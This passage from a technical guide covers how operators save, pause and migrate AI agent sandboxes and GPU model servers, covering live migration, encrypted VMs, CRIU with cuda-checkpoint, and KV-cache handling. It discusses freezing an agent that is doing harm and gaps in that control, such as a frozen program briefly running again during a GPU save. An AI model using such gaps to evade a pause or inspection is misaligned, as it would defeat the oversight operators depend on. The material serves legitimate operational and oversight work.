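Hypervisors usually give a guest virtual devices, which are software, so the hypervisor can read their state and recreate them elsewhere. For speed, an operator can instead assign a physical device directly to the guest, so that the two exchange data without going through the hypervisor. Part of the guest's state is then in the device's own queues and registers, and the hypervisor may be unable to read it or load it into another device. The device may also write to the guest's memory without causing the faults that mark a page as dirty, so pre-copy would miss those changes.

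The device's maker can solve this by adding functions that save and restore the device's state. With Oracle's network cards, data still passes directly between the guest and the card, but the hypervisor controls the card's settings, so the hypervisor and the card can together move the connection's state to another host.

Many other devices lack such functions. As of August 2026, Google Cloud doesn't offer live migration for guests with GPUs or with TPUs, which are Google's own AI processors. Nor does it offer it for H4D machines, whose network cards can access other machines' memory directly, or for physical machines that customers rent whole, without a hypervisor. Guests with GPUs have to stop during maintenance. Most get 60 minutes' notice, but three of the newer types, A4X, A4 and A3 Ultra, get only 10.

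Google Cloud can move data on local disks along with the guest, except on H4D machines and on Z3 storage machines with more than 18 TiB of local data. Copying 18 TiB over the link in the example would take more than two hours.

A cloud company can therefore usually move an agent's sandbox, but it usually has to stop a model server.

### Encrypted virtual machines

Everything described so far requires the hypervisor to read the guest's memory. Some customers don't want their cloud provider to be able to do this, and Intel and AMD sell processors that prevent it. With Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, the processor encrypts the guest's memory with a key that the hypervisor can't obtain, and hides the contents of the guest's registers. A company might run an agent in such a guest to keep its conversations and passwords from the provider.

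The host still decides when the guest's virtual processors run, so the provider can pause the guest, disconnect it from the network or destroy it despite the encryption. But the provider can't take a useful snapshot or move the guest by copying its memory. Feldman-Fitzthum and Murik explain in *Secure Live Migration of Encrypted VMs* that pages encrypted with AMD's earlier SEV technology no longer decrypt after a move, and that the destination doesn't have the keys anyway.

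A migration therefore needs help from software that the guest's owner trusts. IBM Research worked on a version in which a trusted program in the guest's firmware assists the hypervisor. Gupta and Lendacky (2023) reported in *Supporting Live Migration of Confidential VMs in KVM* that AMD planned to use a service inside the guest for SEV-SNP. This service runs with more privileges than the guest's operating system, so the operating system can't interfere with it.

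Intel puts the trusted software in a separate encrypted virtual machine, the migration TD. (TD stands for trust domain, Intel's name for a guest that TDX protects.) The published code for it, *MigTD*, and Intel's *TDX Module TD Migration Spec* (2023) describe the main steps:

1. The migration TD checks whether the source and the destination comply with a policy on where the guest may run.
2. The migration TDs on the two hosts agree on a key to protect their own messages.
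3. The source's migration TD creates a second key, the session key, and sends it to the destination under the protection of the first.
4. The platform exports the guest's private state under the session key, and the destination uses the same key to import it.

The hypervisor can carry the data between the hosts but cannot read it. But the customer has to trust the migration TD as well as the processor, because a faulty migration TD could send the session key to the wrong machine.

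Clouds have been slow to offer live migration for encrypted virtual machines. Intel's *TD Migration Application Binary Interface (ABI) Reference* (2026) dates from June 2026, so the company is still developing the platform's support for it. As of August 2026, Google Cloud migrates encrypted virtual machines only if they use AMD's older SEV on its N2D or C3D machines. It has to stop all others during maintenance, including those that use TDX or SEV-SNP.

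Support in open-source software is also incomplete. OpenStack's *libvirt driver launching instances with memory encryption by AMD SEV-SNP* states that OpenStack, which many organisations use to run their own clouds, supports neither live migration nor suspending for encrypted AMD guests. Suspending in OpenStack means writing the guest's memory to disk, so the provider can still pause the guest. Patra's *KVM* (June 2026) proposed a Linux kernel change that would reject attempts to move a SEV-SNP guest even within the same host, because the kernel doesn't yet transfer all the state such a guest needs.

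An operator who runs an agent in one of these guests should therefore expect maintenance to end the guest's programs. To preserve the agent's work, the operator needs cooperating software inside the guest to save the agent's files and conversation beforehand. If the provider pauses the guest because the agent is doing harm, the guest's memory stays encrypted on that host, and an investigator can examine it only with help from inside the guest or from the platform.

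## Saving and moving programs that run on GPUs and other accelerators

A model server keeps most of its state in GPU memory, which CRIU and hypervisors normally can't read. To save that state, an operator needs either support from the GPU's driver (the software that controls the device) or a record of every command the program has sent to the GPU.

Suppose the workshop runs its agent's model on a rented GPU and wants to lend the GPU to another program overnight. If it shut down the model server and restarted it in the morning, the server would lose whatever it held in memory. To avoid that, the workshop has to move the server's state off the GPU and put it back later.

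### What makes a GPU harder to save than a CPU

A GPU has its own memory and processors. A program on the CPU uses the GPU by calling a library, such as NVIDIA's CUDA, which works with the driver to turn the calls into commands. Most commands either copy data or start a short program on the GPU. Engineers call such a program a kernel, but "GPU function" is clearer because "kernel" also means the core of an operating system.

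A call that starts a GPU function usually returns immediately, so the CPU program can queue more work while the GPU is still running earlier work. The GPU therefore keeps working after the operator freezes the CPU program, and its memory can change while the operator is copying it.

A running GPU function also keeps intermediate results in registers. A tracer can read the registers of a stopped CPU thread, but *CRIUgpu* (Stoyanov, Spišaková and colleagues, 2025) points out that most GPUs don't offer comparable access. The usual solution is to wait until the GPU finishes its active work, because the registers then hold nothing the program still needs.

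Outside developers have to reverse-engineer parts of NVIDIA's system because much of its driver software is closed and the details of its GPUs change from one generation to the next. To build Cricket, an open-source tool for saving GPU programs, developers modified compiled GPU code so that it could recreate the state of a running function.

### Recording calls or asking the driver

Cricket and Microsoft's Singularity, which runs AI jobs on shared GPUs, both use *interception*. The operator loads a substitute library that records each call the program makes to the GPU library and passes it on. To save the program, the system waits for the GPU to finish, then copies the GPU's memory and the record of calls. To restore it, the system repeats the calls that set up the program's memory and queues, then copies the saved data back.

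Interception doesn't need the GPU maker's help, but it adds work to every call, even if nobody takes a snapshot. Stoyanov and colleagues measured this overhead by training a neural network with Cricket, and found that the lost time grew with the length of the training. They describe the growth as exponential, which is surprising because each pass through the training data should make about the same number of calls. The network was tiny, with ten inputs and 50 hidden units, so the GPU had little work per call and the overhead looked especially large. In *CRAC*, Jain and Cooperman (2020) report an overhead of about 1% or less for their own interception system.

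Compatibility is a more serious problem, because programs such as PyTorch, the most popular toolkit for building neural networks, usually have part of the CUDA library built into their files. Engineers have to recompile such a program before a substitute library can receive its CUDA calls.

Replay can also produce a different state from the original. Computers round the results of decimal arithmetic, so the order of operations can change the answer. In the usual 64-bit format, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, but 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A GPU may add thousands of numbers in parallel, in an order that varies between runs. If a restore repeats such calculations instead of copying their results, the program can resume with slightly different numbers, and the differences can build up over a long training run.

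NVIDIA added a second method to its driver in version 550, along with a program called cuda-checkpoint to control it. The driver already tracks which memory and queues each program uses, so the method doesn't need a record of calls, and it adds no overhead while the program runs. But operators can save only what NVIDIA has chosen to support. According to NVIDIA, the first version handled one process at a time, couldn't save memory shared between processes and couldn't move a program to another GPU.

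The driver is the better choice for most operators, because interception requires recompiling each customer's program and so isn't really transparent. Interception is still useful for research into things the driver can't do.

### How CRIUgpu saves and restores a program

CRIUgpu connects the driver's method to CRIU through plugins, which have been part of CRIU since version 4.0. To save the workshop's model server from an NVIDIA GPU, it works as follows:

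1. CRIU tells the driver, through cuda-checkpoint, to lock the server's GPU calls. The driver holds back new calls that would affect the GPU and waits for active work to finish. If this takes longer than 10 seconds, CRIUgpu by default gives up and tries to return every process to its original state.
2. CRIU freezes the server's CPU threads through ptrace.
3. The driver copies the server's GPU memory, and a description of its queues and other GPU objects, into the host's memory.
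4. The driver releases the GPU. The server now holds nothing on the device, so CRIU can treat it as an ordinary process.
5. CRIU writes everything to storage.

To restore the server, CRIU first rebuilds the process, including the GPU data in its host memory. The driver then creates new queues and other objects on the GPU, copies the data back to its original addresses and unlocks the calls.

The CPU threads have to be paused during the copy because some programs react to an unresponsive GPU. Ollama, which runs models on the user's own computer, restarts GPU tasks that stop responding. If the operator used cuda-checkpoint alone, Ollama's CPU threads would keep running and might restart a task during the save.

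An operator who only needs to free the GPU can stop after the fourth step and leave the server in host memory. The workshop could then run its other program overnight without writing the model to disk. This requires enough free host memory, which some machines lack. One machine that Stoyanov and colleagues used had four V100 GPUs with 128 GB of memory in total but only 120 GB of host memory, so it couldn't have held the contents of four full GPUs.

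In *Reverse-engineering NVIDIA's cuda-checkpoint for faster cold starts*, Finn tested the method on a small program that kept a counter in GPU memory. After the save, the program no longer appeared in NVIDIA's list of processes using the GPU. Finn changed the counter in the saved copy to 424242 and restored the program, and its next reply was 424243. Operators therefore need to protect saved GPU state from tampering, as they do with Firecracker memory files.

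For AMD's GPUs, CRIU communicates with a Linux kernel driver that takes the program's queues off the GPU and can save the state of functions it has interrupted partway through. CRIU writes the GPU state straight to its snapshot files without first moving it into the process's host memory.

### Why freezing the container first blocks the save

Container software normally uses the cgroup freezer to stop a container before saving it. If the container uses an NVIDIA GPU, cuda-checkpoint must first lock the process that uses the GPU. It can't do this while the process is frozen, so it waits until someone resumes the process.

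Finn's investigation suggests the reason is that cuda-checkpoint relies on a thread inside the target process. The CUDA library starts this thread, which copies the GPU memory when cuda-checkpoint sends it a command. The cgroup freezer stops this thread along with all the others. Ptrace stops threads individually, so CRIU can let this one run while the rest stay frozen.

CRIUgpu therefore avoids the freezer. If the container is already frozen, CRIUgpu resumes it, locks the GPU calls, stops the CPU threads through ptrace, and leaves the container frozen after the save. This works well for routine maintenance, but a program that the operator froze because it was doing harm would briefly run again. The lock took between a quarter and half a second in tests with two sizes of the language model GPT-2, and CRIUgpu times out after 10 seconds. The operator should cut the container's network access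 before saving a program that was frozen for doing harm.

This method also relies on code inside the process it is saving, so the operator may be unable to save a program's GPU state if the program has crashed or its CUDA thread no longer responds. A hypervisor, by contrast, can copy the memory of a virtual machine that has crashed.

### How long saving and restoring take

Stoyanov and colleagues measured these times for training jobs:

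| Model | GPUs | Data | Save | Restore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | One H100 | 54 GB in GPU memory | 77.4 s | 38.8 s |
| Llama 3.1 8B | One A100 | 54 GB in GPU memory | 146.4 s | 98.9 s |
| GPT-2 Small | One A100 | 9.9 GB snapshot | 12.8 s | 8.3 s |
| GPT-2 Small | Two A100s | 20.5 GB snapshot | 26.5 s | 17.2 s |
| GPT-2 Small | Four A100s | 41.0 GB snapshot | 55.1 s | 35.1 s |

The H100 is a newer GPU than the A100, but its server also had more host memory and processor cores, so the first two rows don't compare the GPUs alone. All these servers stored snapshots on hard disks. On the H100, writing the memory to storage took 47 of the 77 seconds, so faster storage would probably shorten the total considerably.

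The GPT-2 snapshots grow with the number of GPUs because each GPU holds its own copy of the model. Saving four GPUs took slightly more than four times as long as saving one, although Stoyanov and colleagues call the scaling efficient. If the GPUs had saved in parallel at full speed, the time would have stayed at about 13 seconds.

Copying the data off the GPU is also slower than the hardware allows. For the largest GPT-2 model, with 58 GB in GPU memory, this step took about 28 seconds, or roughly 2 GB a second. Stoyanov and colleagues attribute the delay to memory bandwidth. Finn found a different cause on an RTX 4090, a GPU for desktop computers. Saving about 8.4 GiB took 2.75 seconds, and the host's kernel spent 2.08 of those preparing fresh memory to receive the data. He cut a full save and restore from 4.5 seconds to 1.2 by having the kernel allocate memory in 2 MB pages instead of 4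 KB ones, preparing the memory in advance and sending commands more directly. He didn't change the program or the driver, but preparing memory in advance relies on undocumented details that an update could change.

NVIDIA's engineers sped up restores by changing CRIU to read many parts of a snapshot at once. In May 2026, NVIDIA reported that this cut the time to restore a 129 GiB snapshot of a server running gpt-oss-120b, an openly available OpenAI model, from 119 seconds with standard CRIU to 15 seconds. The changes weren't yet part of the released software.

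Operators can also save time by restoring less of a program's state. Agents that analyse data may work in a notebook, a document in which they run short pieces of code one at a time. *LooseLeaf* (2026) estimates that restoring a whole GPU notebook session before each piece of code takes a median of 4.38 seconds with CRIU and cuda-checkpoint, and 2.50 seconds with GCR, a newer research system. LooseLeaf restores only the data and libraries that the next piece of code needs, which takes 0.71 seconds. It has to analyse the notebook's code to identify them, so the method doesn't work for arbitrary programs.

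### How PhoenixOS copies while the GPU works

CRIUgpu stops the program for the whole save. A hypervisor can avoid most of this stop for ordinary memory by using pre-copy, but pre-copy relies on detecting which pages the program has changed, and GPUs don't provide a way to do that. PhoenixOS, a research system, works out the changes from the program's calls. *PARALLELGPUOS* (Huang, Wei and colleagues, 2024) describes it under an earlier name.

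A GPU program divides its memory into buffers, and each GPU function usually uses only a few of them. PhoenixOS intercepts the call that starts a function and predicts which buffers the function will write to. For functions in NVIDIA's own libraries, which made up as much as 95% of the functions in some programs, this information is in the documentation. For other functions, PhoenixOS checks the values the program passes to the function. If a value matches an address inside one of the program's buffers, PhoenixOS assumes the function will both read and write that buffer.

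If PhoenixOS wrongly guesses that a function will change a buffer, it only does some unnecessary copying. If it misses a buffer that the function does change, the snapshot could contain a mixture of old and new data. PhoenixOS can miss a buffer when the function finds that buffer's address inside another buffer.

To catch missed buffers, PhoenixOS prepares a modified version of each function whose behaviour it has to guess. Before each write, the added code compares the address with the predicted buffers and reports any write outside them. PhoenixOS runs these versions only during a save or restore, so they don't slow the program at other times.

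For a migration, the process is similar to pre-copy:

1. PhoenixOS copies the buffers to the destination while the GPU keeps working.
2. It records each buffer that a GPU function was expected to change, and adds any that the checks find it had missed.
3. When it has copied every buffer once, it stops the program and waits for the GPU to finish.
4. It copies the changed buffers again and starts the program on the destination.

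If too many buffers have changed, PhoenixOS can hold back new GPU functions, send a record of them to the destination and run them there instead.

For periodic snapshots, PhoenixOS uses copy-on-write, duplicating each buffer before a function changes it. Missing a buffer is more serious here because the function overwrites data that belonged in the snapshot. PhoenixOS then has to discard the snapshot and start again, and it can stop the GPU during the next attempt.

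Huang and colleagues examined 162 functions whose behaviour PhoenixOS has to predict and found that it predicted every buffer correctly. In their test, moving a program running Llama 2 13B between two A100s stopped it for 0.4 seconds, compared with 7.9 seconds for a system that stopped the GPU throughout the move. They wrote the slower system themselves from Microsoft's description of Singularity, because Singularity's code was not public.

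The result shows that live migration of a GPU program is possible, but the tests used one GPU per program. PhoenixOS needs a rule for each GPU library call that a program makes. Fifty rules were enough for the tested programs, but CUDA 12.3 has 2,449 calls. According to *Foundry* (2026), PhoenixOS and similar systems also can't directly restore *CUDA graphs*, which are recorded sequences of GPU functions that a program can launch together. Many model servers use CUDA graphs to run faster, so an operator couldn't use PhoenixOS on those servers without changes.

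### Programs that use several GPUs

With CRIUgpu, the destination machine must have the same type and number of GPUs, in the same order. A snapshot from a machine with four A100s won't restore on one with eight. AMD's plugin can translate the identifiers of individual GPUs, but their number, type, memory size and connections must still be compatible.

When several GPUs share a job, they also have to stop together. Most programs coordinate them through NCCL, NVIDIA's library for exchanging data between GPUs. Suppose two processes train a model, each on its own GPU, and add their results together after every step. The first GPU has started the addition and is waiting for the second. If the operator locks the second process before it starts its part, the first GPU never receives the data it needs. The first process then can't finish locking, because its GPU still has unfinished work.

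When Stoyanov and colleagues wrote their paper, cuda-checkpoint didn't support NCCL. In their tests with several GPUs, they trained copies of a model on a single machine without NCCL. The results therefore don't show that CRIUgpu could save a large model server whose GPUs constantly exchange data through NCCL.

*Concordia* (2026) saves GPU memory at the boundaries of NCCL's exchanges, which are sensible times to save because the GPUs have to coordinate then anyway. A small program stays on each GPU, tracks changes in regions of memory that the application has registered, and saves the changed regions at these boundaries. Registering memory requires some cooperation from the application. If a GPU fails permanently, Concordia can add a replacement to the group without setting up NCCL again from the beginning.

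NVIDIA's *NCCL Release 2.29.7* adds one call that releases the memory NCCL uses for communication between GPUs and another that restores it. The program has to make these calls itself, and in this version they don't work if one process controls several GPUs. They free memory during a pause but don't save the program's state.

### Network cards with direct memory access

Model servers that span several machines often use network cards with RDMA (remote direct memory access). These cards can read or write another machine's memory without involving that machine's CPU. A program first registers the memory that the card may access, then sends requests to the card through queues.

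*XMPIaaS* (2026) reports that CRIU can't save these registrations or queues for InfiniBand, a common type of network for RDMA. This state is split between the kernel and the card. Even if CRIU could copy all of it, the card on the destination machine wouldn't have the same registrations, and the machines at the other end would still be using the old connection's details.

Another machine's card can still write to a frozen machine's registered memory. So to get a consistent snapshot, the operator has to stop all the machines that exchange data and wait for transfers in progress to finish.

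NVIDIA's solution is for the program to close its connections before the snapshot and recreate them afterwards. The operator therefore needs software that already does this, or has to add the code.

### What drivers supported in late 2026

NVIDIA's Dynamo Snapshot combines CRIU and cuda-checkpoint to start model servers quickly. In August 2026, NVIDIA's *Snapshotting GPU Workers* listed this support for three widely used model servers:

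| Model server | One GPU | Several GPUs in one machine | Several machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM | Supported | Highly experimental | In development |
| SGLang | Supported | In development | In development |
| TensorRT-LLM | Experimental | In development | In development |

NVIDIA describes the whole feature as experimental. It requires driver version 580 or newer, and 590 for tests with several GPUs. This is some progress since April 2026, when *Foundry* reported that the driver couldn't save memory shared between processes and was therefore unsuitable for running a model across several GPUs.

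However, Dynamo Snapshot takes its snapshot after the server has loaded the model but before it has connected to the rest of the system or answered any requests. The server signals that it is ready, then waits in a loop until the snapshot is complete. Because no conversation has started, the server can leave its empty KV cache out of the snapshot, which reduced one snapshot from about 190 GiB to 6 GiB. NVIDIA says a restored server is ready in about 10 seconds, compared with about a minute for an ordinary start. This would help the workshop restart its server in the morning, but it wouldn't restore the previous evening's conversations.

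Support can also vary between similar GPUs. In the forum post *Running cuda-checkpoint on SGLang fails on H200, but succeeds on H100*, a user with driver version 575 reported that saving the SGLang model server worked on an H100 but failed on its successor, the H200. Operators should therefore test saving and restoring on the exact GPU, driver and model server they plan to use.

This method doesn't work with the encryption in NVIDIA's Confidential Computing, which protects data on the GPU from the owner of the machine, much as TDX and SEV-SNP protect a virtual machine's memory. In *Inquiry on Checkpointing on Confidential Computing*, a thread on NVIDIA's forum, a user reported that cuda-checkpoint failed with an "operation not supported" error. The person who replied confirmed that live migration doesn't work either, because a malicious owner could use it to move a customer's data to a machine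 of the owner's choosing, and said a safe version would have to verify the destination first.

Virtual GPUs are easier to move than whole ones. The GPU maker's software on the host divides a physical GPU among several guests and controls each guest's share, so it can save that share and recreate it elsewhere. VMware's hypervisor, for example, can migrate guests that use NVIDIA's virtual GPUs. Large model servers usually need direct access to whole GPUs, so virtual GPUs don't help most of their operators.

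### Maintenance of machines that can't migrate

Google Cloud gives 10 minutes' notice before stopping some types of GPU machine for maintenance, which may be too short for a full snapshot. Saving a machine with eight GPUs and 54 GB in use on each would take 10.3 minutes if it took eight times as long as the H100 test. The actual time would depend heavily on the storage, and newer GPUs have more memory to save. The operator would also need a second machine with the same GPUs before the program could continue.

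It is usually better to start a replacement model server before maintenance begins. The weights are already in files, so the operator can load them on another machine, send new requests there and let the old server finish the replies in progress. A snapshot like NVIDIA's can make the replacement available sooner. If no other GPU is free, the server must stop, and the agents that depend on it must wait or use another model.

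Training software saves the model's weights and the training progress at regular intervals, because starting over would lose days or weeks of work. It has to do this even when no maintenance is planned, since hardware often fails. Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training Llama 3.1 405B on 16,000 GPUs, or about one every three hours. With enough warning, the operator can order one more save just before the machine stops, so the job loses almost nothing.

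CRIUgpu has plugins only for NVIDIA's and AMD's GPUs, so a program running on Google's TPUs has to save its own weights and progress before the machine stops and load them when it restarts.

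## Pausing and moving a conversation on a model server

Most agents can be paused without saving any GPU memory. If the workshop shuts down its model server overnight, it can load the weights from disk in the morning, send the server the text of the agent's conversation, and let the agent continue.

This works because the weights stay the same and one copy of them serves many conversations at once. Each conversation has its own text, a few settings and a KV cache, which the server can recompute from the text. Saving the whole GPU program would also copy everyone else's conversations and the weights, which are already on disk.

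An agent is easiest to move while it waits for a tool, because the server isn't generating a reply then. The operator can send the agent's next request to any server with the same model. Interrupting a reply takes slightly more care.

### How a server suspends a reply

Models read and write *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. During *prefill*, the server processes all the text in a request, many tokens at a time, and stores the results in the KV cache. It then generates the reply one token at a time. At each step, the model reads the cached results for the earlier tokens, produces a new token and adds that token's results to the cache without changing the earlier ones.

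The server can suspend a reply between two tokens by leaving that request out of the next step while the other conversations continue. It can keep the suspended request's cache in GPU memory, copy it to the host's memory, or discard it and process the text again later.

vLLM's pause command acts on a whole server and has three modes. "Abort" ends all replies in progress, "wait" lets them finish, and "keep" freezes them until the operator resumes the server. "Abort" is the default, so an operator who wants to continue unfinished replies later has to choose "keep". To stop a single agent, the operator can abort its request by identifier. In SGLang, pause and continue are administrator commands, which the operator can protect with a separate key.

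Both projects document these commands for reinforcement learning, where the trainer pauses the server to load new weights. If the weights change during the pause, a different version of the model finishes the reply, so an operator who only wants to pause an agent should not change the weights. vLLM can free the cache's memory during a pause while keeping the weights on the GPU, and it recomputes the frozen requests after the server wakes.

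### How large the cache is

A model processes each token in a series of layers. In every layer, the cache stores a *key*, which the model uses to judge how relevant the token is to later ones, and a *value*, which holds the information that it passes on. Each layer has several sets of these, called key-value heads, and the head dimension is the number of values in each key. The size of the cache in bytes is

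2 × layers × key-value heads × head dimension × bytes per number × tokens

Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, 8 key-value heads and a head dimension of 128, and normally uses 2 bytes per number. The keys and values for each token therefore take up 2 × 32 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 131,072 bytes. For a conversation of 100,000 tokens, they take up 13.1 GB, nearly as much as the model's 16 GB of weights, and take about 2.1 seconds to send over a 50 Gbit/s link. The conversation's text, at 4 bytes per token, is only 400 KB.

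The cache size varies a lot between models. According to *Llumnix* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2024), the older Llama 2 13B needs 3.2 GB for about 4,000 tokens. That is roughly six times as much per token as Llama 3.1 8B. Most of the difference comes from the number of key-value heads, which newer models reduce by sharing each one among several parts of a layer. *Vesta* (2026) lists other ways to shrink the cache, such as storing each number with less precision. Some recent models store keys and values in compressed form, so the formula doesn't apply to them.

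### Whether to keep the cache during a pause

A suspended conversation uses no GPU processor time, but its cache takes up memory that active conversations could use. Choi and Joshi (2026), in *Adaptive KV Retention for LLM Agents at Human-Approval Timescales*, measured this effect for agents waiting for a person to approve an action. They ran Llama 3.1 70B on four H100 GPUs and forced the server to keep the caches of 72 suspended conversations. The server then completed 41% fewer requests from active users. When a suspended agent returned, its first token arrived in about 70 milliseconds if the server had kept the cache and about 700 milliseconds if the cache had been discarded.

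The recomputation was this quick partly because the conversations were short. The median conversation had 8,400 tokens, and 5,400 of those were instructions shared by all the agents and still in the cache. An agent with 100,000 tokens of its own would wait much longer.

To choose between GPU and host memory, Choi and Joshi assign a penalty of α to each second a cache waits on the GPU and a fixed penalty of β to restoring it from host memory. Moving the cache has the lower penalty if the wait is longer than β/α, which was about one second on their server. A person's approval takes minutes or hours, so they move the cache as soon as the agent stops.

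Host memory can also fill up. In one test, a system called MORI still had 21.9% of the caches when their agents returned, compared with 17.6% for Choi and Joshi's method. But MORI completed only 0.83 active requests a second, while their method completed 1.07. Keeping as many caches as possible is therefore a poor goal. The size of the gap is uncertain, though, because the researchers had to write their own version of MORI and made up the waiting times.

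Tool calls are harder to plan for. In coding recordings that Choi and Joshi cite, half of the calls finished within 1.1 seconds and 90% within about 2 seconds, but *TripleKV* (2026) describes caches that sit idle for 100 seconds or more. According to *Ask the Tool, Don't Guess* (2026), a few percent of calls account for two thirds of the tool time, and a call's name, arguments and history don't reveal which ones will be long. The paper proposes reading the tool's progress instead. *Continuum* (2025) sets a time limit after which the server may discard the cache. *TripleKV* moves caches to solid-state drives and starts reading them back before the tool finishes.

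An operator who pauses an agent overnight doesn't need any of these predictions and can free the GPU memory at once. But if the operator leaves the cache in place, it may be gone later. Under load, the standard version of vLLM kept all the caches when 25 conversations were suspended, but only 10 to 14% of them when 50 or more were.

### Moving the cache or moving the text

To continue a conversation on another server, the operator can copy the cache, or send the text and let the new server recompute it. Ding, Liu and Xu (2026), in *Pallas*, compared the two for Qwen3-32B on a slow link of 300 Mbit/s:

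| Conversation | Copy the cache | Send the text and recompute |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens | 7.2 s | 0.6 s |
| 2,000 tokens | 14.3 s | 1.2 s |
| 4,000 tokens | 29.1 s | 2.1 s |

Copying the cache is faster than recomputing it if the link can carry the cache for more tokens per second than the new server can process. In this test, the server processed about 1,900 tokens a second and the cache took up 262,144 bytes per token, so copying and recomputing would take equally long on a link of about 4 Gbit/s. For Llama 3.1 8B on a 50 Gbit/s link, a server would have to process nearly 48,000 tokens a second for recomputing to be as fast as copying.

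This explains an apparent disagreement between two systems from 2024. *ServerlessLLM* (2024) describes recomputing as generally much faster than copying, while Sun and colleagues copy the cache. Both choices were reasonable, because the servers in *ServerlessLLM* were connected by a 10 Gbit/s network, while Sun and colleagues used a 64 Gbit/s network.

Tokens near the end of a long conversation also take more work to recompute than those near the beginning, because each new token has to be compared with all the earlier ones. When GPU memory runs short, the system in *Rethinking KV Cache Eviction for Agentic LLM Serving* (Fan, Meng and colleagues, 2026) therefore keeps the beginning that many conversations share, discards the oldest part of what remains, and keeps the end. With GPU memory alone, this cut the average wait for the first token by up to 60% compared with SGLang. An operator who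 moves a conversation can divide the work in the same way, recomputing the early part on the new server while the old one sends the rest.

The fastest transfer is still a bad choice if the new server is busy. *From Inference Engine to Inference Control Plane* (2026) adds the new server's queue to the transfer time and also considers waiting for the old server. *Vesta* makes a similar calculation for each request.

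### Live migration of a reply

Sun and colleagues adapted the live migration of virtual machines to single requests. Their system, Llumnix, moves a reply while the model is still writing it:

1. The source server asks the destination to reserve memory for the existing cache. If there isn't enough, the reply stays where it is.
2. The source copies the cache while it continues to generate tokens.
3. It copies the results for the tokens that it generated during the first copy.
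4. When only the latest step remains, it suspends the reply and copies that too.
5. The source frees its memory and tells the destination to continue.

A server only adds to the cache, so Llumnix, unlike a hypervisor, doesn't need to track dirty pages or send anything twice. After each round, the source checks whether the reply has finished and cancels the move if it has.

In tests with LLaMA-7B and LLaMA-30B, the interruption lasted about 20 to 30 milliseconds regardless of the conversation's length, less time than either model took to produce one token. Recomputing an 8,000-token conversation on LLaMA-30B would have stopped the reply for 3.5 seconds. Other conversations on the two servers slowed by no more than 1% during the move.

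*ServerlessLLM* instead sends text in rounds. While the destination recomputes the cache from that text, the source keeps generating tokens, which the destination processes in the next round. Recomputing the cache for 1,000 tokens takes about as long as generating 100, so each round has roughly a tenth as many tokens to process as the one before. When few tokens remain, the source stops generating and sends them. *ServerlessLLM* estimates that recomputation takes seconds and sending the tokens takes milliseconds. Its results combine the pauses with model startup time, so they can't be compared directly with Llumnix's 20 to 30 milliseconds.

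*CascadeInfer* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses Llumnix's method to group conversations by length, because GPUs work less efficiently when short and long ones share a batch. As a conversation grows, it moves to a server for longer ones. CascadeInfer copies caches directly between GPUs, whereas Llumnix copies them through host memory. It allows at most three transfers at a time, and any other reply stays on its current server. Under heavy load, users waited on average 36 to 66% less time for the first token than with Llumnix.

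Ding and colleagues designed Pallas for servers at mobile phone masts, where a user may move to another mast during a reply. Pallas predicts the move, has the next server recompute the cache for the conversation so far, and sends that server the cache for new tokens as they are generated. In a simulation of repeated moves with Llama 3 8B, Pallas interrupted the reply for an average of 0.15 seconds, compared with 0.84 seconds for recomputing after the move and 19.6 seconds for copying the whole cache. The benefit would be smaller in data centres because their links are faster.

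All these methods need the source server to be working when the move begins. Dynamo, NVIDIA's software for coordinating model servers, can continue a reply after a server fails. It keeps a record of the tokens and sends them to a healthy server, as NVIDIA's *Request Migration Architecture* explains. The feature is off by default. The new server has to reprocess the text, so a user with a long conversation would probably notice a delay, although NVIDIA's *Request Migration* says there is "no interruption visible to the client".

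Developers often require a model's output to follow a fixed format, such as JSON, so that a program can read it. Dynamo's method can break this format when it moves a conversation. The new server starts checking the format from the beginning, even though the old server has already written part of the output, and NVIDIA warns that this can produce duplicated or nested JSON. If the output is an agent's tool call, the harness should discard it and ask for the whole reply again.

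### Why the conversation may continue differently

A conversation restored with an exact copy of its text and cache may still continue differently, because the server usually picks each token at random, using probabilities from the model. To make the same choices after a pause, the server would also have to save the state of its random number generator. Restarting the generator from its original seed (the number used to set it up) isn't enough if the server has already used some of the random numbers.

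The output can vary even if the server always picks the most likely token. If "reserve" and "wait" are almost equally likely as the next word in the workshop agent's reply, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the server picks, and the rest of the reply may then differ.

The usual explanation, that a GPU adds numbers in an unpredictable order, is incomplete according to *The Token Not Taken* (2026), which cites work by Thinking Machines Lab. Many GPU functions give identical results whenever their inputs have the same shape, but servers process conversations in batches, and the batch size can change the order of the additions. A resumed conversation will usually share its batches with different requests. If the server also recomputes the cache, the rounding in the cache may change too.

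Engineers can prevent this with GPU functions that give the same result for any batch, but *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) notes that these are slower. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes an alternative called LLM-42, which generates tokens normally, then verifies them and goes back if they are wrong. Most of the extra work is done only for requests that need repeatable output. SGLang also offers a repeatable mode. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) identifies differences in hardware as another cause of variation, and customers often can't control these.

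An uninterrupted conversation would vary from run to run for the same reasons, so a different continuation doesn't mean that the restore failed. Because of this variation, resuming a copy doesn't reliably show an investigator what an agent would have done, and an agent may make different tool calls after a rollback.

### When another company serves the model

A sandbox operator who rents access to a model can't copy the model's cache or suspend a reply on the provider's server. The simplest approach is to let the current reply finish, save it, and hold back its tool calls. To resume, the harness runs those calls and sends the conversation with the results. After a long pause, the provider has probably discarded the cache, so the first reply may be slower and cost more.

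This works best if the harness keeps the complete conversation, as Codex does. If it keeps only an identifier for a conversation stored by the provider, the operator can restore the snapshot only if the provider still has that conversation. The stored conversation may also have continued since the snapshot. Operators should therefore save their own copy of every message, the instructions, tool definitions, settings and exact model version.

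Some models reason in text that the provider doesn't show the customer, and this hidden reasoning is harder to preserve. If the provider returns it in encrypted form, the harness can save it without reading it and send it back unchanged later, as long as the provider still accepts it. If the reasoning exists only on the provider's servers, the operator can't save it, and a new conversation has to start from the visible messages and tool results. The model may then repeat some of its work or choose a different plan. The operator can reduce this loss by having the agent regularly write its plan and the reasons for its main decisions to a file in the sandbox, but this depends on the agent's cooperation, and the file may leave out something important.

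## Network connections, clocks and duplicated secrets after a restore

When a frozen sandbox resumes, its memory may hold connections that the other side has closed, access tokens that have expired and locks that now belong to another program. If the operator starts two copies from one snapshot, both hold the same keys and may generate the same random numbers.

### What each end of a connection stores

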